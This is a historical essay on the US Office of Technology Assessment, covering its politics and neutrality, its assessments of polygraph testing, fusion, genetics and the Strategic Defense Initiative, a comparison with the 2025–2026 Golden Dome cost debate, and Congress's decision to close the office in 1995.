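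The options were often the weakest part of a report. Eight of the 18 reports did little or nothing to estimate what the options would cost or achieve. The options most often came from staff brainstorming or from the project director "sitting and thinking". OTA's program managers had chosen the 18 as examples of good analysis, so the average report was probably weaker.

The reviewers also tested whether readers could agree on what counted as objective. Ten reports were read by both the reviewers and a group of former congressional staff, and the two groups agreed on only four of them. Both rated OTA's objectivity highly overall, but OTA could not prove it to a suspicious reader by pointing to an agreed standard, so it had to rely on its procedures and reputation.

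### The trouble of the 1970s

OTA did not start with that reputation. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, proposed the first study, on generic drugs, to help his health subcommittee resolve contradictory testimony from drug manufacturers and administration experts. Daddario, OTA's first director, had planned to consult an advisory council of outside experts before approving topics, but the board went ahead a month before the council was due to meet. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975 after the board had pushed the council aside.

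In 1977 the arrangement nearly collapsed. Board members had placed their own aides inside OTA, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), and a *New York Times* columnist accused Kennedy of taking the agency over. Representative Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican, resigned from the board, complaining that Kennedy dominated it. Appropriators cut OTA's budget, and Daddario resigned. Some critics on the left also complained, calling OTA a rubber stamp for the White House that lacked the courage to investigate controversial matters.

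The next director, Russell Peterson, a former governor of Delaware and an active environmentalist, tried to restore Daddario's idea of early warning. He drew up a list of topics for OTA to study whether or not committees had requested them. Several board members chaired committees and saw that these studies would use up resources they wanted for their own requests. Peterson left after about a year.

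John Gibbons, a physicist from Tennessee, took over OTA in 1979. By then the board had begun to distance itself from the work, and it gave up its role in hiring and choosing advisory panels. Gibbons ended cost overruns, surveyed committees each year about what they needed and kept OTA out of partisan fights where he could. In 1984 he refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defense, and OTA lost some Republican support as a result. Still, a joint project of the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute and the left-leaning Brookings Institution reported in 1991 that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes the project's explanation that OTA tried "to avoid taking firm stands on policy issues".

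### Why neutrality was in OTA's interest

The political scientist Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, explains OTA's neutrality by whom its experts worked for. A president's science adviser serves one person, who can reward useful advice and ignore or dismiss an inconvenient adviser. OTA served dozens of committees whose leaders disagreed, and it depended on both parties for its budget. An analyst who pleased one side would anger people who could cut that budget or end the agency. In Bimber's explanation, neutrality was a strategy for survival and did not require OTA's employees to be unusually fair-minded.

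President Nixon abolished his Science Advisory Committee in 1973, after some of its members had publicly opposed his plans for the Safeguard missile defense system and the supersonic airliner. No single member of Congress could have abolished OTA.

But the evenly divided board alone did not produce neutral work, since OTA already had one in 1977, when Republicans thought Kennedy was running the agency. Staff also needed some protection from individual board members, and they probably needed to see how close OTA had come to losing its support. After Republicans won the Senate in 1980, OTA also had to work for committee chairs of both parties at once, which strengthened the incentive that Bimber describes.

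Because OTA avoided taking sides, no member of Congress had a strong reason to fight for it. Bimber noted that OTA's contribution to lawmaking was less formal than that of Congress's other support agencies, and this mattered when Congress closed OTA in 1995. Neutrality could also make a report less useful. If the evidence strongly favored one option, an even-handed list could make the choice look more open than it was. Many of the congressional staff interviewed for the 1993 review thought OTA should say so plainly in such cases.

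### When a citation shows influence

Members of Congress often cited OTA's reports, but these citations are weak evidence of influence, because a member who has already decided how to vote will quote whatever helps. The evidence is better if the report came before the decision and the resulting law reflects something OTA found that others had not been arguing for.

Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) rarely distinguished between Congress using a report and the report changing legislation. In OTA's last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), Representative Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who chaired its board, wrote that one study of climate change had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. That may show that staff used the study, but it doesn't show that the study altered any of the bills. Reports could also take effect slowly. OTA's internal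 reviewers found several laws that clearly reflected its work and were enacted about five years after a report.

### Lie detectors

A polygraph, or lie detector, records changes in a person's breathing, circulation and skin while an examiner asks questions. In February 1983 Jack Brooks, who now chaired the House Government Operations Committee, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, asked OTA how well polygraph tests worked. A month later President Reagan authorized agencies to require employees to take the tests in leak investigations, and the Defense Department proposed using them to screen people with access to highly classified information.

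The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* in November 1983. The report's advisory panel included David Lykken, a psychologist and leading critic of the tests, and David Raskin, who defended some uses of them. The president of a polygraph company and a labor union official also served on the panel. OTA reviewed existing research and left aside privacy and ethics.

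The analysts declined to give one figure for the polygraph's accuracy because tests varied in their questions, examiners and purposes, and studies varied in quality. They found meaningful evidence of validity only for investigations of specific crimes, and those results varied widely. For screening employees, they found only four directly relevant studies, all with serious limitations, and concluded that research had not established that the tests were valid. They also distinguished validity from usefulness. A 1980 survey for the director of central intelligence had called the polygraph the most productive technique in background investigations, but a test can be productive without detecting lies accurately, for example if nervous applicants confess.

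An invented example shows why OTA treated screening separately instead of giving a single accuracy figure for all uses. Suppose a test correctly identifies 90 percent of liars and 90 percent of truthful people. An agency gives it to 1,000 employees, of whom 10 are hiding something. The test catches 9 of them but also flags 99 of the 990 truthful employees, so only about 8 percent of the people it flags are lying. If police give the same test to 100 suspects, half of them guilty, it flags 45 guilty people and 5 innocent ones, so 90 percent of the people it flags are lying.

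Advocates of a law to restrict polygraph testing by private employers found OTA's conclusion useful. The journalist Shuger, in *How to Revolutionize Washington with 140 People*, reported that witnesses and members often cited the study in House and Senate hearings. The House passed its bill by 254 to 158, and the Senate passed its own by 69 to 27 in March 1988, according to the CIA's *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988). In a statement among the CIA's released files, a senator who had introduced an earlier bill with Orrin Hatch of Utah quoted both OTA's finding that there was very little evidence for the validity of screening and its more favorable view of testing in criminal investigations. Shuger wrote that OTA had found the tests "highly unreliable" for screening employees, but OTA had concluded only that nobody had shown them to be reliable.

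The U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* barred most private employers from requiring or requesting lie-detector tests. Cross (1989) estimated that the law eliminated 85 percent of the tests then given. Under strict conditions, employers could still ask an employee to take a test when investigating a particular theft or similar loss.

That exception matches OTA's distinction between screening and investigating a specific incident, and it is the best evidence that the study affected the content of the law. But employers had their own reasons to want the exception, and Congress could have reached it by bargaining. Brooks's committee had also concluded in 1965 and 1976 that there was no adequate evidence for the polygraph's validity, so OTA strengthened a view that some members already held.

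The law's other main exception suggests that OTA's study did not have a large effect. The study covered testing by the federal government, especially proposals to screen its employees, yet Congress exempted federal, state and local governments. If the scientific evidence had been decisive, Congress would have had at least as much reason to limit government screening. Concern for workers' rights and the influence of the security agencies explain the difference better. The study probably made the private-sector law easier to pass and may have helped shape it, but there is little reason to think Congress would have left private employers' testing unrestricted without it.

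### Fusion

In 1980, Congress set a national goal of having a fusion demonstration plant at the turn of the century. OTA concluded in its main fusion report, published in 1987, that with enough money and successful research, the world's fusion programs could learn early in the twenty-first century whether fusion was worth commercializing. Even in favorable circumstances, OTA thought fusion was unlikely to supply a significant share of the country's electricity before the middle of that century. The four options it gave Congress included a much larger independent American program, international collaboration, and closing the program down.

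OTA's fusion forecast was better than the one in the 1980 law because it stated the funding and technical results on which its date depended. It also gave separate dates for when researchers might know enough to decide and when fusion might matter to consumers. Like the government planners of 1976, however, OTA gave no probability that the research would succeed.

OTA's report on fusion at most gave members of Congress a respectable reason to abandon a goal that the government had already stopped funding. Congress soon stopped putting target dates for fusion in its reports, but the Energy Department had given up the 1980 goal before OTA reported, and Senator Johnston proposed a new date six years afterwards.

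In 1995 OTA examined a proposed American tokamak, the Tokamak Physics Experiment, and alternatives to the tokamak design. It told Congress that the department's plans needed much more money than the program was receiving. For fiscal 1996 Congress cut the program's budget by about a third, and the department gave up the machine. This resolved the mismatch between plans and funding that OTA had described, but appropriators were cutting many programs that year, including OTA. The mismatch was also already known, because the department's own advisers had published the necessary budgets in 1990. OTA may have had some influence on both occasions, but the sequence of events gives no good reason to believe that Congress would have acted differently without it.

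### Applied genetics

OTA's 1981 genetics report came too late for the decision it might have helped most, because the bills to regulate recombinant DNA had already died and NIH had relaxed its rules. The report covered the risks of genetic engineering and its uses in medicine, industry and farming. OTA told Congress it could leave policy to NIH and the regulators, make the NIH guidelines binding on everyone, require approval before anyone released a modified organism, pass a comprehensive law or tell NIH to withdraw the guidelines.

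OTA dealt with the uncertainty by listing responses suited to very different levels of risk. This was fair to people who disagreed, but members could learn little from the list itself about how likely an accident was. Congress passed no general law on genetic engineering, in effect choosing the first option, which was to do nothing. That outcome cannot show that OTA persuaded anyone. Blair credits OTA with taking up biotechnology early, and the report may well have informed later discussions, though that is a smaller achievement than changing a law.

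Kennedy, who sponsored the main Senate bill, had sat on OTA's board since its first meeting, and he could have requested an assessment when he held the first hearing on genetic engineering in April 1975. If it had taken the 26 months that later became typical, the report would have appeared in June 1977, the month of the Falmouth meeting. That would have been too early to include the specialists' evidence, but a team already at work could have briefed the Senate on it before Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill in September. However, Republicans were accusing him that year of running OTA, and they might not have trusted a study he had requested.

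### Help that came after the report

OTA's most useful work for Congress may have come after publication, when members were writing bills. In the late 1980s, two committees were debating changes to the Clean Air Act. Blair recalls that after OTA published its assessment, committee staff from both parties asked its analysts to estimate how particular provisions would affect particular states. Senator Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican on the board, described this as OTA's "shared staff" function. If a member asks how a clause would affect Ohio, for instance, and rewrites it in response, the analysis has changed a decision even if nobody cites OTA in the debate.

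Blair also recalls that Representative John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who led the House committee on energy, was grateful for OTA's study of competition among electric utilities. Many utilities had told him that the industry would fall apart, but OTA concluded that careful deregulation was technically possible. Shuger describes a more direct case, involving a 10 percent tax credit for industrial energy saving. OTA found that the credit had almost no effect because companies would invest only in energy savings that paid for themselves within three years. Congress then dropped the credit.

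These accounts come from a former manager and an admiring journalist, and neither examines what else was pushing Congress in the same direction. Still, the kind of influence they describe is more plausible than a long report changing members' minds. Blair says staff read the reports more than members did, and that some committee staff "devoured" them. OTA mainly influenced the committees that requested studies. Most members had little contact with it and little reason to notice what it did for them.

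## How Congress's own assessors judged the Strategic Defense Initiative

OTA's worst quarrel with the Reagan administration began with a background paper on missile defense. On March 23, 1983, President Reagan ended a televised speech on military spending by calling for a research program to end the threat of nuclear missiles and make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon turned this into the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars.

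### A goal without a standard

Reagan warned that scientists might not finish the task before the end of the century. He gave no probability of success and did not say how many missiles a successful defense would have to stop.

Reagan's officials gave different accounts of what the missile defense was supposed to do. Four days after his speech, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said on television that the administration wanted a "thoroughly reliable and total" defense and that he saw no reason it could not be done. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, said a defense only had to convince an adversary that an attack would fail. Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon's advanced research agency, thought that stopping even half the missiles would make war less likely. When a House bill described the president's aim as saving lives in wartime, the Pentagon's general counsel, William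 Taft, replied that the aim was to prevent war. These officials were describing different systems. A system that could stop half of a Soviet attack might save enough American missiles to discourage a first strike, but thousands of warheads would still get through.

The Pentagon asked a panel under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, to plan the research. Its Defensive Technologies Study judged the technical challenges great but not insurmountable. The panel thought a vigorous program would let the government decide in the early 1990s whether to build a defense. The administration planned to spend about $26 billion over the first five years. The panel's forecast was more careful than Reagan's 1983 speech because it gave a date only for a decision, not for a working shield. Like the fusion plans of 1976, it depended on funding.

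### Why the first minutes mattered

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) expected Congress to ask about SDI, so it hired a former employee, the MIT physicist and future secretary of defense Ashton Carter, to write a background paper. When the paper was about half done, Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas asked OTA to publish it in time for hearings in April 1984.

Ashton Carter's *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984) examined several kinds of laser, as well as particle beams, microwave generators and small projectiles fired from satellites. Carter had full access to classified studies but thought an unclassified paper could give an adequate picture, because the physics was well known and nobody had designed a system in enough detail for the secrets to matter. The lack of a detailed design also limited what he could calculate. Analysts in the Safeguard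 debate had argued about specific radars and interceptors, but most of the SDI technologies existed only on paper, so Carter looked for problems that would affect any version of them.

The new weapons were meant to attack missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while the engines burn. A large missile could carry ten warheads, which it released along with decoys after the engines stopped, so destroying it before then would eliminate them all. A rising missile also gives off too much heat for an attacker to imitate cheaply, and it is more fragile than a warhead. But the defender has to detect the launch, then aim and fire from space over enemy territory, within minutes of the start of a war. The engines of the new American MX missile burned for three minutes and those of the Soviet SS-18 for about five.

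To show the scale of the task, Carter sketched a nationwide defense against 1,400 Soviet missiles, each carrying ten warheads. He gave every warhead nine decoys to confuse the defense in space and one more for reentry. Most of his assumptions favored the defender. A chemical laser on a satellite would have to hold its beam on each missile for five seconds. If it began firing 30 seconds after launch and continued until the missiles' engines stopped at three minutes, it would have 150 seconds, enough to destroy 30 missiles. But because the satellites orbit the Earth, only about one in 32 would be over the Soviet missile fields at any moment. Of 160 lasers, five would be in position, enough to destroy 150 of the 1,400 missiles.

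Carter therefore added lasers that used a nuclear explosion to produce X-rays. Each could ideally destroy 50 missiles, so the United States would need 28 in position and about 900 altogether. That meant putting about 900 nuclear explosives in orbit. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985) explains that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids basing nuclear weapons in space.

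Carter assumed that each of the first two layers of the defense would stop 90 percent of what it faced.

| Part of the flight | What the defense would face | What the United States would need |
|---|---|---|
| Boost phase | 1,400 missiles | 160 chemical lasers and 900 X-ray lasers |
| Coasting through space | 1,400 warheads and 12,600 decoys | 28,000 interceptors at two bases |
| Reentry | 140 warheads and 140 decoys | 140,000 interceptors at more than 1,000 sites |

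So many interceptors would be needed because the Soviet Union could choose where to concentrate its attack. Each of the two bases would have to be ready for all 14,000 objects in space. Each reentry site would protect only the area within about 50 kilometers and could not help the others. Even 140,000 interceptors would be half the number needed for complete coverage. If the Soviet Union doubled its missiles, the United States would have to double its X-ray lasers and interceptors, and Carter thought the American side of this race would certainly cost more.

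### How an opponent could respond

The Soviet Union could also build missiles that finished burning sooner. Studies for the Pentagon showed that a missile about the size of the MX could burn out in less than a minute if it carried 25 percent less payload. Carter calculated that each chemical laser would then have 30 seconds instead of 150 to fire, and could destroy six missiles instead of 30. The engines would stop at 80 to 90 kilometers, where the air still protects a missile from X-ray lasers and some particle beams.

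The Soviet Union could also shield its missiles, add decoys, launch all its missiles at once or attack the satellites. Carter thought attacking the satellites was probably the most attractive option. He found that experts had already identified a countermeasure to every proposed weapon. These generally needed only existing technology, while the defense needed devices that nobody had built even in a laboratory.

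Some advocates multiplied the layers' failure rates to argue that a defense could be nearly perfect. If 25 percent of the warheads get past the first layer, 15 percent of those get past the second and 10 percent of those get past the third, only about 0.4 percent reach their targets, or about 50 out of 14,000. Carter objected that a layer's performance depends on how many warheads reach it. Suppose the first layer lets through half the warheads instead of the planned quarter, and the second has only enough interceptors for a quarter. The second layer then stops about 3,000 of the 7,000 warheads. Even if the last layer still stops 90 percent of the rest, about 400 get through, eight times as many as in the first calculation.

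### Why a perfect defense was different

Carter tested Reagan's goal in its literal form because so much of the public debate concerned it, though he did not claim to know whether Reagan meant his words literally. He called a defense near-perfect if it let through no more than 100 megatons, about 1 percent of the Soviet arsenal. This was a generous definition, since he estimated that five megatons over the ten largest American cities could kill several million people.

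He used a small example to show why defending cities costs much more than defending missiles. Suppose an enemy fires one warhead at each of ten silos, and the United States wants to save one silo so that it can retaliate. It can choose a silo at the last moment and defend only that one, which takes a single interceptor. If the targets are ten cities, the enemy can send all ten warheads to any one of them, so saving every city takes ten interceptors at each, or 100 in total. If the enemy then doubles its warheads, the United States needs one more interceptor for the silos and 100 more for the cities.

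Supporters often compared SDI with the atomic bomb and the moon landings, which had also faced skeptics. Carter replied that the engineers on those projects had no opponent trying to defeat their designs. The designers of a missile defense had to prepare for every tactic an opponent might choose, and the opponent needed only one that worked. Air defense crews in the Second World War improved raid by raid, but the operators of a missile defense would have no chance to learn from experience, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear war.

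Carter concluded that a near-perfect defense was too unlikely to be "the basis of public expectation or national policy". He called this a technical judgment and admitted that nobody could prove it about future technology. He left open whether a partial defense was worth having, because that depended on disputed ideas about deterring nuclear war.

Carter's paper was useful partly because it chose a numerical standard for judging SDI. The administration had given none, and without a stated goal nobody could measure the program's progress. A supporter of SDI could fairly object that Carter had refuted an extreme version of the program when several officials were already describing something more modest, but Weinberger had endorsed the extreme version in public.

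### The Pentagon asks OTA to withdraw the paper

Pressler released the paper on April 24, 1984, and said it showed little or no hope that beam weapons would end the nuclear threat. The next day John Gibbons, OTA's director, read long passages of it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. On June 4 Taft, by then the deputy secretary of defense, asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". The Fletcher panel and scientists at Los Alamos, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, had written detailed criticisms of it.

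Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside reviewers: Charles Townes, a physicist who advised Weinberger; William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief; and Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general. All three praised the paper and told Gibbons not to withdraw it, so he refused the Pentagon's request.

In the Heritage Foundation's critique that November, Warner accused OTA of putting its opposition to SDI ahead of balanced analysis. He objected that Carter was associated with the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, and that all three reviewers were unsympathetic to the program. Townes had said publicly that a perfect defense was "quite impractical". Warner did not mention that Carter had thanked Kent in his acknowledgments for help with the paper, which made Kent a poor choice as an independent judge. Carter had also thanked Richard Garwin, Sidney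 Drell and George Rathjens, all prominent critics of Safeguard, though he thanked people from the weapons laboratories too.

Warner's complaints about procedure were stronger than his technical case. OTA's board did not have to approve background papers and saw this one only a day before its release. The paper cost $29,700, just below the $30,000 that Gibbons could spend without asking the board. Carter and his program manager, Peter Sharfman, showed a draft to an Army official but never obtained formal clearance from the Pentagon or the Energy Department. A scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory complained that the paper revealed protected ideas. A Pentagon inquiry found nobody in the department deliberately at fault, and the FBI declined to investigate without a request from OTA's board or one of the agencies concerned. Warner wrote that experts had thoroughly documented the paper's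 technical failings, but he did not describe any error or show how correcting one would change Carter's conclusion.

The paper's admirers also caused trouble by overstating its official standing. It carried Carter's name, and the board had only just ordered a full assessment, but the astronomer Carl Sagan recommended it as a report by OTA, and others treated it as Congress's official verdict on missile defense. Warner sensibly proposed that OTA state publicly that the paper was not official, and that it print an agency's comments in any study that relied on the agency's information, as GAO did. He also wanted each study's advisory panel to be able to veto the report, which would have let outside experts suppress findings they disliked.

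### Three larger studies

OTA had formed an advisory panel for the full assessment, and Warner complained that critics of SDI outnumbered sympathizers on it by about four to one. The assessment appeared in September 1985, alongside the anti-satellite report, which the same panel and staff had worked on. OTA considered a range of goals and found that no defense could assure the survival of the American population if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. The analysts thought more modest defenses might be possible, but they could not yet say how effective an affordable one would be. This broader work by a large team confirmed Carter's main judgment, although he sat on the panel himself.

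The American Physical Society, the main professional association of American physicists, published its own study in April 1987. The study group included scientists from the weapons laboratories and had access to classified information. The physicists found that the proposed beam weapons generally needed to improve by a factor of 100 or more in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defense. They estimated that even under the best circumstances, learning enough for an informed decision would take at least a decade of intensive research. That put the decision in the late 1990s at the earliest, whereas the Fletcher panel had put it in the early 1990s.

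By then the Pentagon planned to start with small rockets that would destroy missiles by collision, a technology the physicists had not studied. Supporters of SDI could therefore accept the society's finding about lasers and still argue for an early deployment. In its 1988 report, OTA thought that, under optimistic assumptions, the United States could deploy this first phase between 1995 and 2000, and that it might destroy anywhere from a few to a modest fraction of Soviet long-range missile warheads. A second phase would have to tell warheads from decoys. OTA thought researchers might learn by the mid-to-late 1990s whether that was feasible if Congress provided more money each year than it had so far. These were conditional forecasts with dates, but OTA again attached no probabilities.

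The 1988 report is best known for OTA's warning of a significant probability that software problems would make the system fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. Computers would have to track thousands of objects, assign weapons and adapt to losses within minutes, with little time for people to intervene. Programmers normally find serious mistakes by running software under the conditions it was written for, but nobody could stage a full nuclear attack to test this system.

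David Parnas, a software engineer, had resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985 for much the same reason. Others on the panel thought the Pentagon could make the problem manageable by letting parts of the system work independently, so that one error would not disable everything. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories, who had led the 1980 fusion review, pointed to the telephone network as a vast computer system that worked reliably. The network shows that engineers can build large, dependable systems, but telephone companies had improved it through decades of daily use, and no enemy was trying to confuse it with tactics its designers had never seen. Simulations could have found many errors in the missile defense software, but they could not have shown that the programmers had anticipated what the Soviet Union would do.

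### What Congress paid

Congress gave SDI less than Reagan requested every year but still increased its budget quickly. These approximate figures cover the Defense Department's share.

| Fiscal year | Request | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 1986 | $3.7 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 1987 | $4.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 1988 | $5.2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 1989 | $4.5 billion | $3.7 billion |

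Congress provided less than $15 billion over the five years, well short of the $26 billion the administration had planned. The Fletcher panel's date for a decision, like the fusion dates, therefore depended on funding that never came.

The timing gives little reason to credit the assessors with the cuts. Congress made its largest cut relative to the request in the fiscal 1987 budget, about a year after OTA's first full assessment but before the physicists published theirs. In the budget decided after the physicists' study, Congress provided about the same share of the request as the year before. Members had other reasons to resist. A December 1985 law required them to reduce the deficit, and many objected to the administration's claim that the Antiballistic Missile Treaty allowed it to test new kinds of defense. Democrats also took control of the Senate in January 1987.

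The assessors had not argued against research either. A senator could accept everything in Carter's paper and still vote for the full request, hoping for a partial defense or a better bargaining position with Moscow. The technical studies probably did more to weaken the case for early deployment, because they gave members specific reasons to think a system built in the 1990s would accomplish little. But their effect there, too, is hard to separate from that of the dispute over the treaty.

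In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal of the Strategic Defense Initiative to stopping a limited attack, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the program. By then the government had spent roughly $30 billion without deploying a shield. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995.

### Golden Dome

President Trump revived the idea of a national missile shield in an executive order of January 27, 2025, and soon named it Golden Dome. Unlike Reagan, he gave a cost and a completion date that people can check. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and be complete in three years, before he left office, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, later raised the cost estimate to $185 billion.

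In a study published early in 2025, an American Physical Society panel estimated that the United States would need about 16,000 interceptors in orbit to try to stop ten solid-fuel North Korean missiles launched almost together. The main reason was the one Carter had given in 1984, that most satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. Cheaper launches have made it more affordable to put thousands of satellites in orbit, but most of them would still be in the wrong place.

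The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in 2025 that the space-based parts of Golden Dome alone could cost as much as $542 billion over 20 years, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). It then priced a whole system at the request of Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat. The CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that developing, deploying and operating one for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion. Just over $1 trillion of that was for acquisition, and the CBO attributed about 70 percent of the acquisition cost to interceptors in space. Even so, the CBO did not expect the system to be "an impenetrable shield" against a large Russian or Chinese attack, Chomsky reported in *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system*.

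The administration had given no details of the system, so the office's analysts had to assume a design based on the executive order. They said it was impossible to estimate the long-term cost of the actual plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026). Hussein (2026), writing for the Associated Press, quoted the office's description of its work as "one illustrative approach". Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026) reported that Guetlein objected to the use of outdated costs, but that he and other defenders declined to explain exactly where they disagreed.

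Part of the gap between Guetlein's $185 billion and CBO's $1.2 trillion may come from CBO's inclusion of 20 years of operation, but operating costs explain only a small part of it. Leaving out the space-based interceptors would not close the gap either, because the rest of CBO's system would still cost about $300 billion to acquire. Guetlein must therefore be planning a smaller system than the executive order describes, expecting much lower prices, or both, and Congress cannot tell which without the design.

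Senators from both parties have complained about this. At an April hearing, they asked whether the administration was cutting Congress out, according to Legis1. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) describes another hearing on September 29. Angus King, an independent from Maine, concluded that nationwide coverage was "not in the cards" and asked who would be protected and who would not. Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, told CBO's David Mosher that she wanted "more informed analysis in the future". Mosher replied that the Golden Dome office had first briefed CBO five days earlier, more than four months after the estimate came out.

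In 1983, by contrast, Carter and Sharfman held high security clearances, and Carter spent three days at Livermore learning about the X-ray laser. But OTA could not force an agency to share its plans, so even if it had survived, Congress might still not have had better access to information about Golden Dome. Members would have had a staff whose job was to judge whether the interceptors could work, as well as what they might cost.

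The administration has also avoided the usual appropriations process by funding Golden Dome through reconciliation, which lets a Senate majority pass budget measures without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Congress provided $24.4 billion that way in 2025, and the administration wanted nearly all of its $17.5 billion request for fiscal 2027 to come the same way. In August 2026 Guetlein warned that the project would not exist unless Congress made its funding a priority (Novelly 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*).

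In November Mike Rogers, the Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senate appropriators put $9.4 billion, a little over half of the request, into the regular defense bill for Golden Dome work that the administration had wanted to fund through reconciliation, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The Republican-led committee said that relying on reconciliation threatened the program's success, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. Its stated objection was to unstable funding, and it did not dispute the $185 billion estimate or the promised date. Later that month the White House asked Congress to allow $5 billion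 more for Golden Dome under a temporary spending law, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*.

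## Why Congress closed the Office and who does its work now

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in November 1994, and OTA lost the committee leaders who had relied on it most. The new majority had promised in its campaign platform, the Contract with America, to shrink the agencies that served Congress. OTA then spent about $22 million a year and could have up to 143 permanent employees. Temporary staff and contractors brought the total to nearly 200.

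### Five weeks in 1995

Ron Packard, the California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, left OTA out of the spending bill for fiscal 1996. In June Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, offered a compromise that would move OTA's work to CRS with $15 million in funding and 50 fewer jobs. Henry Hyde, a conservative from Illinois, argued for it, saying "we downsize to the bone, but we do not lose the function".

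The House accepted Houghton's terms by 228 to 201 but then voted 213 to 214 against putting them in the bill, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had closed the vote while two of their members were still trying to take part. The leaders agreed to cancel the result. Before the new vote on June 22, Packard warned that the money would come out of the Library of Congress, which would have to stop cataloging a quarter of its new holdings, and that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed the plan. The House adopted it anyway, by 220 to 204, as recorded in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995). (The later history by the Congressional Research Service wrongly says that the amendment failed.)

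OTA had less support in the Senate. The Republican caucus there had already endorsed closing it, and the caucus secretary, Connie Mack of Florida, chaired the subcommittee that wrote the bill. On July 20 senators rejected a similar attempt to save OTA by 54 to 45, although two senior Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, were among its sponsors. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) noted that all but one of the Republicans likely to negotiate the final version seemed to oppose keeping OTA. On July 27 the negotiators dropped the $15 million and left OTA $3.6 million to shut down. President Clinton vetoed the bill in October, but only because he thought Congress should not fund itself before it had dealt with the rest of the budget. An identical bill soon became law.

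### Four charges

Packard mainly argued that OTA duplicated other agencies' work, but critics had also complained for years that it was slow, biased and useful to only a few members.

There is good evidence that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee who had voted against OTA in 1995, wrote in 2001 that its reports too often came "well after the decisions had been made". OTA's genetics study, for example, appeared after the bills it might have informed had died. Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey answered that many reports were still useful in 2006, but that does not show they came on time. OTA's briefings, testimony and short papers are a better defense. Ashton Carter's paper on missile defense, for example, was ready in time for Senate hearings. The National Academies, which Packard named as an alternative, are no faster. Blair, the former OTA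 manager, testified in 2006 that their studies took 18 months on average, often after six to nine months spent arranging a contract.

The charge of bias came mostly from conservatives. The journalist Donald Lambro wrote in 1980 that OTA's studies always matched Senator Kennedy's views, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on SDI "pernicious and distorted". Statecraft quotes Gingrich describing OTA as a "staff-driven bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats". Kennedy did have too much influence in the 1970s. The complaint about SDI is weaker, because the American Physical Society was just as doubtful about the beam weapons. Packard himself told the House that OTA had "good, solid professionals" and had done a good job. Hyde, Hatch and Stevens also defended OTA, and they were unlikely to defend a liberal pressure group.

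Richard Sclove made a deeper criticism in a report for the Woodrow Wilson Center. He argued that analysts make value judgments when they choose what to study and how to measure it, and that OTA's work could give the misleading impression that these choices were objective. Carter made such a judgment when he tested Reagan's goal in its literal form, but he told his readers he had done so. An analyst who doesn't disclose these judgments can favor one side without making a factual error.

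Critics also said the Office duplicated work done elsewhere, a complaint that Senator Jim Sasser, a Tennessee Democrat, had already made in 1979. In 1995 the House Appropriations Committee expected CRS, GAO, the National Academy of Sciences and universities to do any of the Office's work that Congress still needed. Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, that CRS was busy answering members' questions, and that both were likely to lose money themselves. GAO did lose money. The final negotiators cut its budget by $18.5 million more than the House had, according to the Congressional Record, and its staff fell by 39 percent between 1992 and 1998.

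Other agencies do not appear to have been doing OTA's work already when Congress closed it, since GAO published no technology assessment until 2002. Congress turned first to the National Academies. Blair counted 59 reports that it requested or required in 1997 and 1998, compared with about 22 in a usual two-year Congress, but the number was back to normal by 2001 and 2002. The Academies' reports may not have suited members, or Congress may not have missed long technical studies very much.

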